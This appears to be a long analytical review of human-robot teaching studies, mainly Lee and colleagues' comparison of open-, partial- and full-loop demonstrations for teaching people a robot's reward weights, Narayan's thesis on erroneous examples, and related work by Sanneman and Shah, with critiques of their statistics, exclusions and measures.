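Lee and colleagues also counted how many paths were exactly right, which had been their main measure in 2021 and 2022. Lee writes in his dissertation that this count gave no significant results, so they used regret, which can detect smaller differences. The 2024 paper reports only regret.

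Regret is a sensible measure, but the researchers chose it after seeing no effect on the other measure. If we treat the two measures as two attempts to find an effect, a strict correction would require p < .025, which the regret result (p = .027) just misses. The safest reading is that the full loop made people's mistakes less severe. It may also have made them less frequent, but the study doesn't establish that.

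Dividing regret by the reward of the optimal path didn't change any of the significant findings. This check matters for comparing the domains because scaling the weights to length one divides rewards by 4.72 in the delivery domain but by only 1.39 in the skateboard domain, so one wasted step on foot adds 0.21 to regret in the delivery domain and 0.72 in the skateboard domain.

We can undo the scaling and express regret as a number of wasted actions:

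| Domain | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Skateboard | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

In these units, people did slightly worse in the delivery domain, which was supposed to be easier. The full loop's advantage over the open loop is still larger in the skateboard domain (0.41 actions) than in the delivery domain (0.24), but the difference between domains is much smaller than in the published means. Averaged over both domains, the full loop reduces regret by about 35 percent. Lee found the same pattern of significance using regret divided by the optimal reward, which doesn't depend on the scaling, so the domain difference is probably real, though its size depends heavily on the choice of units.

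### What the learners thought of it

After every interaction, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether it had improved their understanding. Between the teaching and the final tests, they also rated how well they understood the robot, how focused they had been, and how frustrating, confusing and taxing the learning was. Lee and colleagues combined the last three ratings into a score for perceived usability.

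The type of loop made no significant difference to ratings of improvement (p = .22), understanding (p = .41) or attention (p = .21). In the skateboard domain, the average understanding rating was highest in the open-loop group, at 3.59, compared with 3.29 in the full loop and 3.15 in the partial loop. These gaps may be due to chance, but the people who made the worst mistakes didn't rate their understanding lower. Perhaps they felt confident because nobody had tested them yet.

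Usability in the skateboard domain averaged 3.21 for the open loop, 2.82 for the full loop and 2.64 for the partial loop. Only the difference between the open and partial loops was significant (p = .006). Several people in the partial loop said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people can get frustrated when they find out from a test that they have misunderstood something and then get no further help. One participant in the full loop, which does give further help, also complained: "Each time I thought I understood the best strategy I was proved wrong."

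None of the reported tests support the claim in Lee's dissertation that people found the full loop more usable in one of the two domains. The full loop's average was slightly higher than the open loop's in the delivery domain (3.69 against 3.53) and lower in the skateboard domain.

### Could people say what the robot values?

We can also compare the three groups' guesses at the signs of the reward weights, although a few answers are missing because of technical problems.

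| Domain | Open loop | Partial loop | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) | 40 of 68 (59%) |
| Skateboard | 36 of 66 (55%) | 34 of 66 (52%) | 37 of 68 (54%) |

Lee notes that the share of correct answers in the delivery domain rises from open to partial to full. The rise is small, and a simple comparison of the open and full loops gives p ≈ .4. In the skateboard domain, where the full loop had reduced regret the most, the share does not rise.

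People who had the full loop predicted the robot better but weren't noticeably better at describing its reward. Lee suspects that the harder domain led more people to copy what they had seen. The question about the reward may also have been confusing. Moving with the skateboard has a positive weight, but the robot still loses 0.175 points on each such move once the penalty for the action is included. A participant who understood this perfectly might therefore have given the skateboard a negative number.

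### Which part of the loop helped?

Lee and colleagues found that the full loop, with its tests, feedback, remedial teaching and particle filter, worked better than the open loop, which used demonstrations alone, but they couldn't attribute the gain to any one part.

Tests and feedback appear to have produced most of the improvement. Mean regret fell from 0.42 to 0.29 with tests and feedback, about three quarters of the total drop, and from 0.29 to 0.24 with remedial teaching. Neither step was significant on its own, and the study was much too small to measure the effect of the second. The published means and F value imply a standard deviation of about 0.39 between participants, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the partial and full loops of 0.09 in favor of the partial loop to 0.17 in favor of the full loop. Detecting a difference as small as the one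 observed would require about 1,300 people in each group.

The two groups that took tests during the teaching also had an advantage in the final tests, because they had already practiced tracing the robot's path in that domain and comparing their path with the correct one. People in the open loop had only watched. Some of the gain could therefore come from being used to the task, or from having learned to look for alternative routes, even if their idea of the reward stayed the same.

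Giving every group the same median number of interactions doesn't fully equalize the teaching either. The count leaves out feedback, the extra optimal path that learners saw after failing a test. A test also probably takes longer than a demonstration. And matching the median still leaves the learners who struggled most in the full loop with more interactions than anyone in the other groups. The loop is meant to give extra teaching to people who need it, but this makes it harder to claim that the loop helps because it chooses better material.

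None of the groups received remedial teaching without the particle filter. To measure what the filter contributes, researchers could add a group that gets a standard demonstration of each missed component, or give each learner the remedial sequence the robot chose for someone else. If those learners did just as well, the benefit would come from extra practice, and tracking beliefs would be unnecessary. Adding a group that took tests without seeing the correct answers would separate the effect of testing from that of feedback.

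The 2022 curriculum seemed to move past the early concepts too quickly. We also can't tell from the study whether tests between lessons fixed this, because Lee and colleagues didn't report results by the difficulty of the final tests or by the concept each one covered.

### Who took part, and who was left out

Both exclusions, the person who passed every diagnostic test and the one who kept failing the remedial tests, came from the full-loop group.

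Excluding the successful learner slightly disadvantages the full loop, but even a perfect score would lower the group's mean regret by only 0.004. Excluding the person who repeatedly failed the remedial tests could matter more. By a rough calculation, including them would have made the difference between the full and open loops nonsignificant if their regret on the final tests averaged about 1.2, five times the group's mean. That would be a very poor result, but it is possible given their earlier failures.

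The exclusions are also uneven. An equally confused or inattentive open-loop participant would have stayed in the data, because the open loop has no tests to reveal the problem. To compare ways of teaching people in general, it would be better to keep everyone in the group they started in, including those who need no help and those who don't respond to it.

The full-loop group was recruited first, so people weren't randomly assigned between it and the other two groups. People who sign up on Prolific at different times can differ in experience or motivation. There is no sign that they did here, but random assignment would have ruled this out as an explanation.

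The participants were paid online workers aged 18 to 67, with an average age of 32, and about 70 percent were men. Some paid online workers click through demonstrations without much thought. In the full loop, participants can't move on to the next lesson until they pass a test, so the loop may have helped partly by keeping people attentive. The attention ratings don't support this idea, but they were above 4 out of 5 in every group, which left little room for a difference.

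The plain shapes in the grid worlds kept prior knowledge out of the experiment, but a person with a real delivery robot would already suspect that mud is bad. They might need fewer lessons, in which case the loop would help less. But if the robot's reward contradicted common sense, tests might be especially useful for finding the person's wrong assumptions. A 10-square delivery grid also has far fewer plausible paths than a street or a house. The final tests came right after the teaching, so the study doesn't show whether the full loop's advantage lasts even a day.

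### Why did the domain matter so much?

Lee thinks the best way to teach depends on the domain. Sanneman and Shah have proposed measuring a domain's complexity by counting its reward features, which would make delivery and skateboard equally complex, since both have three. Lee argues that we should also consider how the features interact and how fine the trade-offs are.

In the delivery domain, a learner can often look at one patch of mud or one recharging station and decide whether the detour is worthwhile. In the skateboard domain, the learner has to plan the whole route, because a nearby skateboard may be useless if it's in the wrong direction, while one further away may be worth fetching for a long trip. The weights are also closer together, so fetching the skateboard, following the path and walking straight to the goal can differ in reward by a fraction of a point. The grid also has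 24 squares instead of 10.

Lee suggests that familiarity may also matter, though he didn't test it. He cites a study by Qian and Unhelkar in which participants found the smallest domain the hardest. It had 400 states, while the others had 3,200 and 80,000, but its robot moved in less intuitive ways.

On this account, a demanding way of teaching helps most when the domain is also demanding. That is plausible, and the skateboard domain also produced the clearest effects in the group's 2021 and 2022 studies. The group changed that domain's reward between 2022 and 2024. In the older version, walking, riding and following the path each had its own penalty, and people found it even harder to infer the signs. The domain therefore stood out under more than one set of weights, which suggests that route planning matters more than the exact numbers.

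But two domains can't show which of these differences is responsible. The skateboard domain has more complicated routes, finer trade-offs and a larger grid, and its learners received twice as many interactions. Regret was also higher to begin with, so there was more room for improvement. Researchers could test Lee's account by changing one property at a time, for example by giving the delivery robot finer weights while keeping the same ten squares.

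A robot's designers would need to know before teaching begins whether the full loop is worth the effort in their domain, but Lee describes predicting when results will transfer between domains as an open question. He also found that in the earlier studies, people who did well in one domain didn't consistently do well in another, so designers couldn't find out by quickly testing the learner in a familiar domain either.

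### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the comparison between open, partial and full loops. It also found no test of the loop on a physical robot, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

The closest follow-up is *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a Carnegie Mellon thesis by Rithika Narayan. She reused the curriculum and the partial loop with 39 people and varied only the form of the diagnostic tests. On the final tests right after the teaching, participants traced significantly more optimal paths in the delivery domain than in the skateboard domain (p = .015), and their regret was lower (p < .001). The number of optimal paths doesn't depend on how the weights are scaled, so this result supports the view that the skateboard domain is harder. It doesn't show that the loop helps more in the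 skateboard domain, because no participants had the open or full loop.

Narayan describes the 2024 study as evidence that feedback on tests improves people's predictions. The data don't show this, since the partial loop adds exactly this feedback and was not significantly better than the open loop.

In another study, reported in his dissertation, Lee compared a full-loop group with people who were simply told the weights. The full-loop group had the same size and the same mean regret in each domain as the one in the 2024 paper, so it is almost certainly the same 68 people and not a replication. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025), a journal article on the same subject, has the same three authors as the 2024 study, so it isn't an independent check.

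Some recent work uses similar teaching methods or real robots, but it trains people to teach robots. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), people learn to give a robot suitable rewards. They set each reward with a slider and then see the ideal value beside their own. The exercises hold the robot's action fixed while its distance from the target changes, so trainees can learn one relationship at a time. This is close to the partial loop's combination of scaffolding and feedback.

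*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study with a real robot arm on a tabletop. People gave the arm demonstrations to correct a reward it had learned wrongly. In one condition, the arm first moved according to its current reward, so the person could see what was wrong before correcting it. A physical test of the closed loop could use a similar setup, in which the person predicts the arm's next movement and then watches it. The person would have to judge continuous motion, where two paths may differ only slightly, and the researchers would need a way to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

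## Would it be enough to tell people the reward weights?

The full loop uses a long series of demonstrations and tests to teach a reward with only three weights, which a robot could simply print. The Carnegie Mellon group had suspected that people would struggle to turn numbers into predictions, and Lee tested this in an exploratory study for his dissertation.

A person who can read the weights can skip the inference that Lee and colleagues expect of a learner, but still has to do all the planning.

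### A detour that pays only on a long trip

Suppose the skateboard is two moves behind the robot, in the opposite direction from the goal. To fetch it, the robot walks back two moves, picks it up and rides two moves to where it started. At 1 point per action on foot and 0.175 per move on the skateboard, this costs 2 + 1 + 2 × 0.175 = 3.35 points. Every move after that costs 0.825 points less than it would on foot. If the goal is d moves from the start, the robot should fetch the skateboard when

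0.825 × d > 3.35,

which means that the goal must be at least five moves away. If it is four moves away, walking is better by only 0.05 points.

Someone who knows all three weights could still get this wrong. They have to think of going backwards, count the moves on both routes and add up the points lost on each. They also have to remember that riding still loses points overall. A person who thinks the robot gains points by riding would send it back for the skateboard even when the goal is close.

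### Weights alone, the loop alone, or both

Lee's study had 204 participants from Prolific, with 68 in each of three groups. The weights-alone group saw a bar graph of the weights with their numerical values, then answered the rating questions and took the final tests without any demonstrations or practice. The full-loop group went through the loop without seeing the weights, and the joint group had both.

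The weights stayed on the screen during the final tests, so the two groups that received them didn't have to memorize them. A perfect planner in either group would have had zero regret. The domains and final tests were the same kind as in the comparison of the three loops. Lee expected the joint group to do best and the weights-alone group to do worst.

The table gives each group's average. Lower regret is better. The other measures are ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

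| Measure | Domain | Full loop | Joint | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Delivery | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Regret | Skateboard | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Attention | Delivery | 4.27 | 4.52 | 4.17 |
| Attention | Skateboard | 4.17 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| Usability | Delivery | 3.69 | 3.57 | 3.82 |
| Usability | Skateboard | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.69 |
| Improvement | Delivery | 3.44 | 3.85 | not asked |
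| Improvement | Skateboard | 3.13 | 3.73 | not asked |
| Understanding | Delivery | 4.02 | 4.35 | 4.15 |
| Understanding | Skateboard | 3.29 | 4.03 | 4.28 |

Averaged over the two domains, regret was 0.66 with the weights alone, 0.24 with the full loop and 0.22 with both. The weights-alone group did significantly worse than each of the others (p < .001). Most of the difference came from the skateboard domain. In the delivery domain, the group given both did significantly better than the weights-alone group (p = .005), but the full-loop group's advantage was not significant (p = .08).

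Lee suggests that telling people the weights alone becomes less adequate as a domain gets more complex. The published means exaggerate this pattern because of how the weights are scaled. In the robot's original points, the weights-alone group lost 1.2 points per test in the delivery domain and 1.5 in the skateboard domain, while the full-loop group lost 0.75 and 0.45. The gap between the groups is a little over twice as large in the skateboard domain, but the published means make it look eight times as large. About half of the increase comes from the full-loop group losing fewer points in the skateboard domain than in the delivery domain.

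People lost 1.2 points per test in the delivery domain even though they could see the weights. The arithmetic was easy, as they only had to know that 3 is more than 2 and less than 4. Some participants may have overlooked a route or misunderstood what a feature meant. One wrote afterwards that "an example puzzle with optimal moves demonstrated" might have helped.

### Was it planning or lack of practice?

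The weights-alone group had never traced a path in either domain before the final tests. The other two groups had done so repeatedly, had seen the correct path after each mistake, and had spent far longer on the task. The study therefore shows that the weights alone aren't enough preparation, but not how much of the group's difficulty came from planning and how much from unfamiliarity with the task.

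Researchers could separate these by giving another group the weights and the same number of practice tests, with feedback but no demonstrations. They could also add a display that totals the reward of any path the learner draws. Learners would then not have to do the arithmetic, so any remaining errors would come mostly from not finding the best route.

Lee compares his result with another group's study of a model that predicted apartment prices from eight features. People who saw all the details of the model were the worst at simulating its predictions, and those researchers suspected information overload. Predicting a price from such a model takes only multiplication and addition, not planning. So if a robot's reward had eight features, people might have trouble with the numbers before they started looking for routes.

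### People felt they understood

The weights-alone group rated their understanding significantly higher than the full-loop group did (p < .001), but then made much worse predictions. Of the five groups in Lee's two studies, only the weights-alone group rated their understanding higher, on average, in the skateboard domain than in the delivery domain. The other four groups had all watched the robot make some surprising choices in the skateboard domain.

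Lee notes that participants might have answered differently after the final tests. The weights-alone group knew exactly what the robot valued, so they had some reason to be confident. But they were asked whether they understood the "game strategy", which includes knowing what to do with the weights.

The usability ratings have the same problem. In the skateboard domain, people found the weights alone significantly more usable than either version of the loop (p < .001 for both), but in the delivery domain there was no significant difference. The usability questions covered only the learning, which for the weights-alone group meant reading a page, and that group answered them before the hard part began.

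Lee worries that people who feel they understand may stop learning too soon, and his data support this concern. He sees it as a reason for the robot to test them. If a robot showed its owner three reward weights and asked whether they were clear, the owner would probably say yes, even without understanding them.

### Which groups can we compare?

Lee seems to have reused the full-loop group from his comparison of the three loops. If so, he recruited that group before the weights-alone and joint groups, and participants can't have been randomly assigned to all three, though the dissertation says they were. The two exclusions from the full-loop group also have no counterpart in the weights-alone group, which had no lessons.

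The comparison between the joint and weights-alone groups is the most trustworthy because both groups belong to the new study. In the skateboard domain, the weights-alone group's regret was 0.75 higher than the joint group's and 0.74 higher than the full-loop group's. Differences in recruitment are therefore unlikely to explain the full loop's advantage there. They could matter more in the delivery domain, where the full loop's advantage was small and uncertain.

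The weights-alone group and the open-loop group, which saw demonstrations without tests or feedback, came from separate studies. The open-loop group had an average regret of 0.42, against 0.66 for the weights-alone group. Lee doesn't report a significance test for this difference. Judging by the published F values, it is probably too large to be chance, though the separate recruitment makes this less certain. In the delivery domain the two groups were close, at 0.21 and 0.25, so a page of numbers may have worked about as well there as a series of demonstrations, and it would have been much quicker.

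### Did the weights add anything to the loop?

The joint group's regret was slightly lower than the full-loop group's, but the difference was not significant. Based on the published F value, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.12 in favor of the loop alone to 0.17 in favor of adding the weights. A benefit of 0.17 would remove about two thirds of the full-loop group's remaining regret, so the results are consistent with a large improvement as well as with none.

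The ratings showed a clearer difference. People in the joint group reported more attention than those in the full-loop group (p = .033), felt that each interaction improved their understanding more (p = .001) and rated their overall understanding higher (p < .001), but they didn't find the loop any more usable. Lee concludes that the two kinds of explanation can reinforce each other. One participant said a demonstration had confirmed how important it was to get the skateboard. Another already knew to avoid a certain square and would have moved just as the robot did.

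The second comment points to a possible reason why regret barely fell. The loop chooses demonstrations that narrow down the weights, but the joint group already had the weights, and Lee describes no change to the lessons for this group. People learn nothing new from a demonstration that the penalty for mud is at least two actions if they can read that it is three. The joint group might have learned more from demonstrations of routes that are hard to find, such as going backwards for the skateboard.

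Lee also doesn't report whether people in the joint group passed more diagnostic tests or needed less remedial teaching. If they did, showing the weights would be worthwhile even if it didn't affect regret, because it would shorten the lessons.

These figures come from the February 2024 dissertation. Lee and colleagues published their journal article on demonstrations and reward communication in December 2025, and any revised figures in it should replace these.

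### Why did other experiments favor the weights?

Lee ran his study partly because Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that telling people the weights worked best. Their *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed comparing explanations that describe the reward's features with explanations that show behavior. They warned that people might not be able to turn weights into an optimal plan, and predicted that describing features would work better in simple domains and showing behavior in complex ones.

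*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that rewards with more features were harder to understand and increased people's workload, but that giving people the weights directly was effective regardless of the number of features. According to Lee, people performed better with the weights, and rated them higher, than with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that shows the robot in the states where the gap between its best and worst actions is largest.

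This conflicts with Lee's result less than it seems to, partly because HIGHLIGHTS is a fixed selection of examples, while Lee compared the weights with a loop that also tested people and corrected their mistakes. The closest match to HIGHLIGHTS in his data is the open-loop group, whose advantage over the weights was much less certain.

How understanding is measured matters too. Sanneman and Shah plan to have people describe what the robot considers, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several paths, and trace the best path themselves. The overall score counts these four measures equally. A person who has just read the weights can do well on the first two by repeating them, while a person who has only watched the robot must first work out which features count. Lee told every group the features in advance and scored only the traced paths.

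The two teams also varied different kinds of complexity. Sanneman and Shah varied the number of features, one of the four kinds in their plan. Lee's two domains have the same number of features but differ in another of the four, the complexity of the environment, which includes its size. The weights could therefore remain useful as features are added but be inadequate when the routes get harder.

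Sanneman's *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) provides further evidence that knowing a reward and planning with it are separate abilities. In an experiment, she found that the four measures reflect two underlying components: how closely a person's features and weights match the robot's, and how closely their behavior would match.

Her experiments also suggest that giving people complete information about the reward increases their workload. Abstractions, which combine several features into one broader concept, were a promising compromise if the concepts suited the domain and the user. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) have since worked on generating abstractions automatically, using a method from information theory that balances an explanation's complexity against the information it preserves. Lee's domains had only three features, so there was little reason to combine any.

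Sanneman and Shah were mainly interested in people who are teaching a robot what they want and need to know what it has learned so far. If the robot has wrongly learned that mud is harmless, a displayed weight of zero for mud reveals the mistake at once, and the person can correct it without predicting the robot's path. The weights may well be enough for that purpose, even though they did not prepare Lee's participants well to predict where the robot would go.

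## Which learners benefit, and does the learning last?

Learners who predict a robot best may not gain the most from adaptive teaching. Suppose learners who reason about rewards get 80% of the tests right after a fixed set of demonstrations and 85% after adaptive teaching, while learners who copy the robot get 40% and 60%. The reward reasoners score higher under both kinds of teaching, but the copiers gain four times as much. These scores don't measure whether learners still remember the lessons a week later.

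*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) provides the earliest evidence on how people reason about a robot's examples. The table shows which of the three questions this study and the later ones addressed.

| Study | Who predicts well? | Who gains more from adaptive teaching? | Who remembers later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Compared by reasoning style | Compared two fixed sets only | Not tested |
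| Participants' comments from 2021 | Styles recorded, but not compared by score | Not tested | Not tested |
| The 2024 comparison of loops | Compared by type of teaching | Average gain only | Not tested |
| *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* | Compared by reasoning style | Not tested | Tested after 24 to 36 hours |

### Copying the robot or inferring its reward

A learner can predict what a robot will do without thinking about its reward, by picking the demonstration that looks most like the new layout and assuming the robot will do the same thing again. Researchers call this imitation learning. Learners who imitate need different examples from those who infer a reward.

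Lage and colleagues chose one set of examples for each kind of learner. For reward reasoners, they used SCOT. For imitators, they modeled a learner who predicts the robot's action in a new state from its actions in similar states. They then kept adding whichever example left this simulated imitator with the fewest wrong predictions.

The researchers tested the examples on 147 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk in two domains. One was a grid of 81 tiles in five colors, each with its own reward. The other was a simulated HIV treatment, in which a program switched two drugs on or off depending on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. Each participant saw one set of examples, predicted nine actions and then described how they made their predictions.

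In the treatment domain, 78% of participants described imitation and only one person described anything like reward inference. People got 45% of the actions right with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with examples chosen for reward reasoners (p < .001). In the grid, where the choice of examples made no difference, 27% described reward inference, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify.

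Within the grid, the 20 people who described inferring the reward got 66% of the actions right. The 11 imitators got 27%, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. But the reward reasoners did no better with the examples meant for them than with those meant for imitators. A simulated reward reasoner got all nine test questions right with one set and only two with the other. If people had reasoned as the model does, the difference should have been obvious even with 20 participants.

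Some people were probably using features other than color. A few thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said only the colors mattered. So these participants' reasoning style was strongly related to their scores, but matching the examples to that style did not help them.

### What learners wrote in 2021

Lee and colleagues looked for the same two styles in the optional comments from their 2021 studies. Lee selected 47 comments that revealed something about the person's reasoning. He and a second coder, who had no part in the study, then labeled them independently.

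| Label | Lee | Second coder | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 25 | 27 | 23 |
| Imitation | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Unclear | 15 | 11 | 9 |

The coders gave 79% of the comments the same label. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.64, which is usually considered moderate to substantial.

One participant did by hand almost exactly what an IRL algorithm does. In the 2021 delivery domain, where exiting earned zero, the participant wrote a for the value of moving onto a yellow square (the disguised mud), b for a white square and c for the delivery, then turned five demonstrations into inequalities. In one demonstration, the robot made the delivery across five yellow and five white squares, so

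5a + 5b + c > 0.

In another, the robot exited when the trip would have crossed six yellow squares and two white ones, so

6a + 2b + c < 0.

The participant assumed that b was −1. The two inequalities then put c between 5 − 5a and 2 − 6a, which is possible only if a is below −3, so c must be above 20. Both limits were right. A delivery earned 26 points, and a move through mud took away 3 points on top of the usual 1 for an action.

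At the other extreme, someone described the main effort as "memorising the patterns of each level/stage". But the same person also wondered how the yellow squares affected the score, and both coders labeled that comment as reward inference. Fifteen people left more than one comment. Eight seemed to keep the same style throughout, four changed, and in three cases the coders disagreed about whether the style had changed. (Lee gives the total as 11 in his dissertation, but his own breakdown adds up to 15, the figure in the published article.)

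These counts are weak evidence that people mostly infer rewards, because the 47 comments came from only 27 of the 162 participants. Lee also left out comments that only recalled a particular demonstration, since they show what a person remembered but not how they reasoned. That is a sensible way to code comments, but people who imitate the demonstrations are likely to write just that kind. Lee also thinks the tutorial may have encouraged people to work out the weights, because it told them which features counted and that the reward was a weighted sum of those features.

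The share of comments labeled as reward inference was 32% in the first study, where people saw two or three demonstrations per domain, and 68% in the second, where they saw five. Lee suggests that people may imitate in unfamiliar situations and start to infer rewards as they get used to the domain. Lage and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the amount of imitation in the treatment domain. However, these percentages come from the comments of nine people in the first study and 18 in the second.

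If a person's style changes with the domain or from one lesson to the next, a robot can't classify them once and rely on that label afterwards. The full loop models all learners the same way, as people who infer a reward, and uses the same value of κ for everyone. Its particle filter therefore treats everyone as learning equally well from a demonstration. Lee acknowledges this limitation and calls the framework largely "one-size-fits-all".

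### Learning from other people's mistakes

Rithika Narayan asked participants to explain their answers during the lessons, so her thesis has much more evidence about how people reason than the other studies. It is also the only one of these studies that retested participants on a later day. She completed the thesis in May 2025, and it appeared online in August 2026.

Two classroom techniques may help people learn a robot's reward. One is self-explanation, in which learners put their reasoning into words as they solve a problem. The other is the erroneous example, a wrong solution that learners explain and correct. The idea of testing people again later also came from classroom research. Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle school students learn about decimals, either by finding, explaining and correcting a fictional student's errors or by solving equivalent problems themselves.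 The two groups did about equally well right afterwards. A week later, the students who had corrected errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher.

A replication with 390 students, *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, found the same pattern but a smaller advantage, 0.33 standard deviations. In the replication, the students who solved problems also had to explain their solutions, so explaining alone can't account for the advantage.

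Narayan's participants learned the delivery and skateboard domains in random order. All of them saw the same demonstrations and faced the same layouts in the tests between lessons. Only the format of these tests differed:

- The control group predicted the robot's path, as in the earlier studies.
- The self-explanation group predicted the path and explained the prediction in a text box.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then drew the correct path and explained that too.

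All three groups had the partial loop, so nobody received remedial teaching.

Narayan looked for realistic wrong paths in the answers that participants in the 2024 study had given to the same tests. If more than half of the wrong answers to a test were the same path, she used that path. Otherwise, she looked for wrong paths that earned the same reward and could come from the same false belief. In one delivery test, for example, participants had drawn two routes through the mud with the same number of actions and mud cells. Both made sense for someone who thought a mud cell reduced the reward by less than two actions did. Together they made up most of the wrong answers, so the more common one could serve as the example.

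This adapts the lesson to a typical learner but not to the person taking it. Learners who would have made the common mistake can examine it before answering, but those who would have made a different one have to explain an error that may never have occurred to them.

The format also reveals part of the answer. If a layout has only two sensible routes and the learner knows one is wrong, they can pick the other without understanding why. An adaptive teacher would therefore learn less from a correct answer in this format than in an ordinary test.

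### One day later

Narayan randomly assigned 39 people from Prolific to a control group (14 people), a self-explanation group (13) or an erroneous-example group (12). Everyone took a final test right after the teaching, and 30 took a second one 24 to 36 hours later. Both tests used the control group's format, which asked only for a path.

The type of practice test made no significant difference to any measure:

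| Measure | p |
|---|---|
| Optimal paths, immediate test | .528 |
| Optimal paths, delayed test | .873 |
| Regret, immediate test | .695 |
| Regret, delayed test | .927 |
| Change in optimal paths between the tests | .590 |
| Change in regret between the tests | .234 |
| Ratings of improved understanding | .252 |
| Ratings of how taxing the learning was | .352 |

(The thesis prints the wrong degrees of freedom for these comparisons, but the p-values for the scores and regret are correct for three groups of these sizes.)

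In the abstract, Narayan nevertheless claims that viewing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning improves retention. This claim rests on the direction of the averages. Both groups that wrote explanations drew more optimal paths on the delayed test than on the immediate one, while the control group drew fewer. Average regret fell most in the self-explanation group and rose in the control group. Narayan says in the results and limitations that the differences were not significant, so the claim in the abstract is stronger than the one in the rest of the thesis.

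The self-explanation group had the largest fall in regret, but only 8 of its 13 members came back, compared with 12 of 14 in the control group and 10 of 12 in the erroneous-example group. With only eight people, one or two unusual results can change the average a lot.

It is also odd to call an improvement retention, since someone with perfect memory would get the same score on the second day. The improvement could come from practice on the immediate test, from thinking the problem over between tests, or from chance. Since everyone took the immediate test, it may also have helped the control group remember, which would make any benefit of explaining harder to see. Researchers could avoid this by giving some participants only the delayed test.

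The study was far too small to rule out a useful benefit. A comparison of two groups of ten has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, about twice the advantage in the first decimals study. For the same chance of detecting that study's advantage of 0.62 standard deviations, researchers would need about 42 people in each group, or about 145 to detect the replication's 0.33.

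Narayan estimates that future studies need at least 20 people per group, based on earlier robot studies, or as many as 40, based on the classroom research. Both figures look too low, because the difference between the full and open loops in 2024 was about 0.46 standard deviations, which takes about 75 people per group to detect.

A one-day delay may also be too short to show a benefit, since the advantage in the decimals studies appeared after a week. *Learning from errors?*, which Narayan cites as further support for retention, made a slightly different comparison, between medical students who had been trained to work through erroneous examples and students who had not. The trained students did better on both the immediate and the delayed test. That suggests people may need to learn how to use wrong examples before they benefit from them. Narayan's participants had no such training, and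 some wrote very short or nonsensical explanations.

Erroneous examples may be unpleasant to learn from even when they work. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019) found in *More confusion and frustration, better learning* that mathematics students who worked with erroneous examples did better on a delayed test but showed more confusion and frustration while learning. Students who were more confused and frustrated tended to do worse, so these feelings don't seem to have caused the better learning. A robot teacher that dropped every exercise people found confusing might drop some that help them later.

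These studies don't show whether the benefits of adaptive teaching last. Narayan gave everyone the same fixed curriculum, so she could only compare ways of asking the questions. Lee tested his participants immediately after the lessons. Nobody has yet taught one group with a fixed set of demonstrations and another with the full loop of tests, feedback and a running model of their beliefs, then tested both again after a delay.

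### Do reward reasoners predict better?

The 25 people in the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups wrote 363 explanations. Narayan had two coders sort these into five categories, then classified each person by the kind of explanation they gave most often. The coders agreed on 78% of a sample of 72 explanations that both labeled, with a kappa of 0.63.

| Most common kind of explanation | People | What it refers to |
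|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | 15 | Features, their costs and the trade-offs between them |
| Procedural | 4 | The task or its goal |
| Understanding | 3 | The person's own confusion or confidence |
| Imitation | 2 | Earlier demonstrations and tests |
| Other | 1 | None of these |

One learner who reasoned about the reward decided that a detour to the recharging station, which was disguised as a green shape, was "not worth it" because of the extra distance. An imitator "simply followed the demonstration". Learners who gave procedural explanations restated the goal, such as dropping off the package at its destination.

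On both final tests, reward reasoners on average drew more optimal paths and had lower regret than most of the other groups, though the one person in the "other" category sometimes did better. Narayan reports no statistical test for these differences, and with only two imitators, one would mean little. Still, the pattern agrees with the grid study by Lage and colleagues, where the gap was large and significant.

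Narayan sees this as support for modeling people as IRL learners. It does show that many people can describe a robot's behavior in terms of rewards and costs when they have to explain it. But being asked to explain may have led them to look for reasons they would otherwise have ignored. The control group didn't write explanations, so we can't tell how its members reasoned.

A more serious problem is that reward inference may be a sign that a learner has understood the reward, rather than a cause of better predictions. The coders could recognize reward inference most easily in someone who had already worked out part of the reward. A learner who knows that the detour is too long for the recharge can write that, while one who is lost may write that they are confused, restate the goal, or copy the last demonstration. The explanation and the prediction would then both depend on how much the learner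 had understood.

Effort could produce the same pattern, because someone who rushes through an online study will probably write vague explanations and draw careless paths. Planning ability or comfort with arithmetic might also affect both.

To find out whether the style matters, researchers would have to change it. They could teach one group to compare the rewards of two routes and another to look for the most similar demonstration, and give both the same examples and tests. If the first group then predicted better, that would be much stronger evidence that the style matters. Narayan suggests that roboticists should encourage reward inference in public education about robots, but that makes sense only if encouraging it improves people's predictions.

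### Would reward reasoners gain more from adaptation?

The full loop could plausibly help either reward reasoners or imitators more. It chooses its remedial demonstrations for someone who infers a reward, so a reward reasoner should find them easier to use. But a reward reasoner may have learned enough from the fixed demonstrations to have little left to correct. An imitator makes more mistakes, which gives the loop more opportunities to help, but the remedial demonstrations may not help an imitator who just adds each one to the paths to copy.

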